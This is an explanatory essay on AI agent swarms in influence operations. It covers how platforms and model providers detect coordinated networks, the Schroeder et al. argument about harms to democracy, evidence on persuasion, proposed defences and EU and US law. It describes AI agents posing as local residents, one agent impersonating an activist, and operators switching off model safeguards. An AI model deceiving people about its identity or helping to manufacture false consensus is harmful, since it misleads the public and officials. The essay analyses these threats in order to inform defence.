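A platform can find accounts before they publish anything. Meta reported about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Most were dormant, and Meta thinks the owners were probably storing them so that they would look established when used. Dormant accounts have no wording, links or re-shares to compare, so an outside researcher with only public posts could not have built a coordination network from them.

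A model provider may find a connection that nobody else can, as Anthropic did when it traced the MEK network's separate accounts to one shared agent. The provider can also see what the operators asked the model for.

Outside researchers have the least information about any one account, but they can follow a story from one platform to another and publish their methods for others to check. Silva and colleagues write that data on past and current operations are extremely hard to obtain because most platforms lack transparency. Outsiders can still infer some things from timing, as Li did on Moltbook, but not who typed the instructions.

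When an operator runs an open-weight model privately, the model's provider can't see how it is used, and no other outsider has the full record. The platform where the agents sign up and post can still see their accounts. Investigators may therefore be able to show that the accounts acted together but have little evidence of how much people directed them.

Meta publishes technical indicators from the networks it removes so that other companies and researchers can look for the same operators. In its discussion of fraud, Meta concludes that defenders are less effective alone than together because each sees only part of the activity. The same is probably true of influence operations.

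### Meta's case that detection still works

In an August 2026 report, Meta judged that detection based on behaviour still worked against influence operations that use AI. It had found the networks in the report through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis, and considers these signals hard to hide completely, even with AI.

The detectors in the Telegram test had only public posts, while Meta can also compare devices, sign-ups and payments, which better writing does not disguise. Every network in Meta's report used some generative AI, and Meta still found them.

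A report on networks that Meta removed can only include networks that Meta found, so it can't show what share of networks Meta detects. The report could read the same whether Meta caught ten networks and missed none or caught ten and missed ninety. The published cases do show that using AI doesn't make a network impossible to detect.

The judgement also rests mostly on operations that people ran with AI's help, some of which used AI only for profile photos. Meta warns that defenders will probably not keep their present advantage indefinitely. Under pressure, the operators of Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, have already added several smaller campaigns with different tactics to their original high-volume operation. A detector trained only on the original operation would face the kind of change that greatly reduced the accuracy of Tian and Rizoiu's detectors.

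One way to estimate how many coordinated networks Meta misses is to compare its list with that of a team that searches independently. Suppose the team finds ten networks, four of which Meta had already found. Meta's coverage would then be roughly 40%, and if Meta had found 20 networks in all, the true total would be about 50. This method would probably overestimate Meta's coverage, because companies share leads and both sides are likely to catch the most careless operators.

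Another way is to start with accounts known to be fake, as Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues did by buying engagement. Most of the Facebook and Instagram accounts that supplied it were still there five weeks later. But those accounts may not have belonged to influence operations, so the result doesn't measure how well Meta finds political networks.

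## The argument that agent swarms endanger public debate

Nobody knows how many coordinated networks the platforms miss, so warnings about agent swarms depend partly on forecasts. The most prominent warning is the *Science* article of January 2026 by Schroeder and colleagues, whose 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

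- maintains lasting identities and memory;
- coordinates towards shared objectives while varying its tone and content;
- adapts in real time to engagement, to the platform and to people's responses;
- operates with minimal human oversight;
- can work across platforms.

In their later paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues treat such properties as matters of degree and no longer require agents to work across platforms.

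The *Science* article describes nine ways in which swarms could harm democracy:

1. **Synthetic consensus** makes a view look widely held.
2. **Lost independence** undermines the "wisdom of crowds", because averaging many judgements works only if people form them separately.
3. **Separate realities** keep communities apart, as each hears a version of events tailored to it.
4. **Contaminated training data** carries invented stories into later models. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit, apparently for the programs that collect text for AI developers.
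5. **Harassment** drives politicians, journalists or dissidents out of public life.
6. **Distrust** leads people to withdraw into private groups or fall silent.
7. **Concentrated attention** favours celebrities and political elites, as readers and ranking systems fall back on fame as a sign that an account is real.
8. **Shifted norms** mobilise some voters and discourage others.
9. **Lost legitimacy** weakens courts and electoral commissions, until postponing an election seems acceptable.

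Schroeder and colleagues say these claims are conditional. They expect the harms mainly where platforms reward coordinated messages and reveal little about who is behind them.

### The steps of the argument

The case that swarms can manipulate a public through false consensus has five premises:

1. Agents can coordinate cheaply and with little supervision.
2. They can pass as people.
3. Apparent agreement changes what people believe or consider normal.
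4. Agents can reach enough people for this to matter.
5. Defences will not keep up.

The argument for some of the other harms rests on fewer assumptions. Harassment only has to reach its target, and text meant for training data can have an effect once a crawler collects it. Evidence that agents struggle to win a mass audience is therefore no reason to worry less about either harm.

### Cheap coordination and convincing personas

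In simulations, agents given a goal and a list of teammates organised a campaign. But writing and coordinating posts is only part of the cost of a real campaign. The operator also needs accounts that stay active, knowledge of local politics and a way to reach an audience. IntelEye said only about a tenth of the accounts it bought worked. Schroeder and colleagues concede that experiments with small, locally run models show how cheaply an operator can produce political text but don't show what a complete campaign would cost.

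They expect mixed operations, which they call "cyborg" propaganda, to come first. In these, software drafts and varies the messages, and real influencers, activists or ordinary citizens choose, edit and post them. Language is one reason to keep people involved. Models perform worse in many African languages than in English, so a campaign in those languages may need local speakers. Moderation and fact-checking software has the same weakness, so it doesn't simply protect the communities that speak them. The premise is therefore sound for routine production and coordination, but much less so for strategy.

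Passing as a person is easier, at least in writing. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) cites a study in which AI-written election disinformation was indistinguishable from human journalism in more than half of the cases tested. A single article is a much easier test than months of conversation in a community whose members know one another, and some participants in Lee and Lee's experiment suspected that their agents were following a script. However, people are more likely to remember the personas they see through than the ones that fool them. The MEK network's agent impersonated an activist whose contacts apparently never realised they were talking to software.

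### Whether apparent agreement changes minds

Schroeder and colleagues write that citizens update their opinions "according to peer norms more than evidence". The experiments do not support a claim this strong. Hackenburg and colleagues found that instructing chatbots to use evidence made them more persuasive, while Song and colleagues found that adding more agents had no consistent effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary the number of voices, though, so their result doesn't show that agreement has no effect. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses this process through deception. A hundred agents posing as a hundred residents are manipulating their readers even if every argument they post is sound, because the readers can't inspect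 the false evidence about how many people agree. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure the effect of the arguments without including this deception.

A swarm could also change norms without changing beliefs, if people who feel outnumbered stop speaking up. But the committed minorities in the experiment by Centola and colleagues overturned only an arbitrary naming convention. No one has tested whether the same happens with political views that people care about, so this premise is plausible but weaker than the previous two.

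### Attention as the bottleneck

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the price of reaching people, persuasion by language models costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Saving a quarter to a half is useful to a campaign, but persuasion is still far from free.

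Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found almost none. His most relevant example is a campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% responded, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters contacted, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges. Conversations in the largest persuasion experiment averaged nine minutes, so an hour is a strict standard, but even 1,700 people is a small audience.

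Tadepalli's other evidence from the midterms is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Unlike agents, these advertisements can't answer objections. Polling errors also have many causes, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements.

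More content may not reach more people. According to Schroeder and colleagues, 1% of users saw 70% of what the Russian Internet Research Agency posted on Twitter in 2016. They attribute the limits of that operation to the cost and slow pace of human labour, which AI removes. But if the same few people follow such accounts, a thousand times as many posts could still reach only them. Agents would have to find new audiences, which Schroeder and colleagues expect them to do by mapping social networks and joining communities under suitable personas.

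A campaign can also reach people through sources they already use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a fake video, linked to Russia and probably AI-generated, that falsely accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The video appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims. Chatbot answers reach only the people who ask for them, but those people are already paying attention.

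Journalists and officials can play a similar part. In the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region, 36% of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Schroeder and colleagues point out that low internet use protects many people from direct contact with a swarm, but the connected minority includes many of the journalists, politicians and teachers who shape what everyone else hears. People who hear a claim on the radio may not get the clues that would have revealed where it came from, and a correction posted online may never reach them.

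### Harm without persuasion

DiResta accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of influence campaigns but leaves open whether those campaigns change public opinion. Her essay's title lists power as well as production and persuasion. Power differs from persuasion because a campaign can affect decisions without persuading the public, by changing what people talk about or what officials think the public wants.

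Researchers at Clemson University measured such a change in topic. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, interviewed two of them, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, about Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invented stories about corruption by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The campaign planted each story online and paid influencers to spread it in communities inclined to believe it, until real users repeated it without knowing its origin. The researchers followed 11 stories over a year and a half:

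1. They picked a word that nobody could avoid when telling the story, such as "Cartier" for an invented shopping trip by Zelenskyy's wife.
2. They counted how many posts on X mentioned Zelenskyy, and how many of those also contained the word.
3. They compared the share before and after the story appeared.

In the week after a story's release, an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy concerned it. For the yacht story that Warren described, the share beforehand was almost zero, which makes the rise hard to explain by anything except the campaign. But the count includes posts by people who mocked or corrected the story, and the researchers chose well-documented stories, which may have spread further than most. Storm-1516 also relied on paid influencers, so the study shows what a swarm might achieve rather than what agents have done.

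Linvill argued that changing the conversation can be as powerful as changing minds, because policymakers may assume the conversation reflects what people believe. Suppose a council receives 300 comments on a proposed bus lane, and 180 of them (60%) are in favour. If 100 agents posing as local residents then object, support falls to 45% and the council may drop the plan, although no resident has changed their mind.

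Distrust can do harm even if no agent takes part in the discussion. Even a slight suspicion that one operator runs ten accounts makes their agreement much weaker evidence, just as much when the accounts belong to ten real neighbours. Each exposed campaign gives people a reason for such suspicion, so real residents with a genuine complaint may find it harder to get a hearing. Schroeder and colleagues note that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads distrust, and that people can discredit opponents by falsely accusing them of being bots.

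Some distrust is useful, because a reader who stops relying on anonymous comments is harder to fool. Schroeder and colleagues think that people may turn to accountable news outlets instead. Trust in institutions was also falling before agents arrived, so a further decline would not show that swarms had caused it. But this loss of trust is the hardest harm to dismiss, because it can happen without persuasion or a large swarm if the public knows that swarms are possible.

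### Whether defences can keep up

Schroeder and colleagues want defences to make campaigns more complicated, more expensive and more likely to be discovered. They don't expect any defence to stop every swarm, and a defence can meet their aims even if it misses many agents. The table compares six proposals.

| Remedy | Cost to privacy or anonymity | Effect on agents that use open-weight models | Use so far |
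|---|---|---|---|
| Detection by platforms | Constant monitoring of everyone's behaviour | Works, because it examines accounts | Platforms remove networks |
| AI Influence Observatory | Some risk from sharing data | Works if platforms take part | A proposal |
| Limits on earnings | Low for ordinary users | Works against operators who want money | Partly in US consumer law |
| Proof of personhood | High, depending on the design | Works unless people lend their accounts | Voluntary schemes |
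| Labels for agents | Low if only agents need them | Works only if operators comply | Partly in EU law |
| Safeguards in models | Providers can read users' requests | Almost none | Major AI companies |

**Detection by platforms** would mean scanning live activity for improbable coordination, with public audits of the results. Users could also have an optional "AI shield" on their own devices that marks or hides suspicious posts without sending their reading history anywhere. The shield could share anonymous reports to warn others, though a swarm could flood the system with false reports. Platforms have mixed incentives to act because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue. They do sometimes act, and Jackson and Hendrix mention that X removed a network of 200,000 accounts.

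A platform that suspends accounts can also provoke a government. Schroeder and colleagues recount that Facebook suspended accounts linked to Uganda's government during the 2021 election, and the government soon blocked access to all of Facebook.

**An AI Influence Observatory** would collect evidence from platforms, researchers and journalists and publish verified reports, which national regulators could use. Schroeder and colleagues proposed in the preprint of their *Science* article that the United Nations back the observatory and member states help govern it. In the published version, they describe a looser network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies, perhaps because governments could more easily capture or block a single authority.

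In the United States, policy has moved the other way. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) describes the dismantling of the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which an official accused of "censorship-by-proxy". DiResta rejects the charge, but she helped run the research partnership that the official described as the proxy, so she is not neutral. An observatory would face the same accusation wherever a party in power believed it was being targeted. AI companies could take a more modest step by publishing more of what they see. *Iran's Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that these companies can observe operators debugging code and writing performance reviews, which neither platforms nor governments usually see.

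**Limits on earnings** would deny advertising revenue to content that swarms spread, discount fake engagement in rankings and payments, and require audited figures on bot traffic. Governments could bar platforms that ignore these rules from app stores or advertising markets. The limits would hurt agencies that sell influence and token promoters who depend on attention, but they would have little effect on states that pay for propaganda from their own budgets.

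**Proof of personhood** lets an account show that it belongs to one real person, ideally without revealing who. World ID, for example, issues a credential after scanning the user's iris. If each person can obtain only one credential, an operator with a thousand agents needs credentials from a thousand people. But millions of internet users have no official identification, biometric data is sensitive, and thieves can take over verified accounts. Anonymity can also protect people from their governments. Schroeder and colleagues cite evidence that opponents of Egypt's regime used accounts without personal information and deleted posts that had called for protests. They therefore want platforms to allow verified users to post under pseudonyms, with legal protection against unmasking. Even a perfect system would not stop cyborg propaganda, because real people post the messages.

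Labels for agents would let readers treat a fleet of accounts as a single source. Only honest operators would use them, so readers might come to assume that any unlabeled account is human. Labels therefore need to be backed by a way to detect unlabeled agents. In the preprint, Schroeder and colleagues proposed that companies disclose within 24 hours whether an account interacting with users is human or automated, which assumes that the companies can tell the difference.

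**Safeguards in models** include refusals, bans and standard pre-release tests of how persuasive a model is. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* announced action against Russian and Iranian operations that used invented journalists and a fake think tank. These safeguards don't work on a downloaded model, and the operators in the report by Frenkel and colleagues had mostly switched them off. A pre-release test could still help a developer decide whether to publish a model's weights, which the developer can't take back after publication.

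The premise that defences will fail is therefore strongest for safeguards built into models. Remedies that target accounts or money don't depend on which model an operator uses, so their success rests more on whether platforms and governments apply them. Schroeder and colleagues are pessimistic about that too, because politicians often spread misleading material themselves and may not want to restrict tools that help their campaigns.

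### Legal duties in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest rules. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, whose transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026:

- Providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect.
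- Deployers, meaning those who use a system professionally, must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The duty for text does not apply if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). That deadline has passed. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* adds that nobody has to mark or label material made before August.

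These duties work better for open businesses than for covert campaigns. An operator who hides behind invented residents will not add a label, and an agency could try to use the exception for edited text by having an employee approve each article. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* notes that the disclosure duties apply to deployers in general, not to platforms specifically. The Act also bans harmful manipulation and deception by AI, and the European Commission's *AI Act* says this ban took effect in February 2025. The ban requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it, which would be hard to prove for a hundred comments about a bus lane.

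The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate, and to consider how fake or automated accounts could exploit their service. It doesn't require them to catch every fake account.

US rules are narrower. A Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and the sale of fake followers or views for commercial purposes, but it does little to protect voters from fake political comments. California's bot law, in force since 2019, also covers elections. It forbids using an undisclosed bot to deceive people in order to sell something or influence a vote, but only if the person using the bot intends to mislead them about its artificial identity.

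### Who answers when nobody intended the result

Most of these rules assume that someone set out to deceive. Suppose instead that 500 shopkeepers each use an agent to look after their business, and that the agents run on the same model. Each agent reads about the bus lane, decides that it threatens trade and sends the council an objection that names the shop and discloses that an AI wrote it. The council receives 500 similar letters in one night. No shopkeeper lied or knew what the others' agents were doing, and many might not have objected if someone had asked them.

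Each shopkeeper can fairly be held responsible for one letter, but not for a combined effect that none of them could see. The model's developer might notice 500 similar requests, but only if the agents use its service rather than a downloaded copy of the model. A platform that carried the letters could see all of them. The Digital Services Act comes closest to making a very large platform responsible, because its duty to reduce systemic risks doesn't depend on anyone's intent, but that duty would not apply to a council's own website. Having a platform suppress the letters would also be risky, since the shopkeepers may share a real interest and have every right to express it.

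The council is better placed to prevent the mistake. It can read the letters for their arguments and survey a random sample of residents to estimate how many people hold each view. An operator who adds thousands of comments to a consultation gains no extra weight in a survey that samples from the council's own records of residents.
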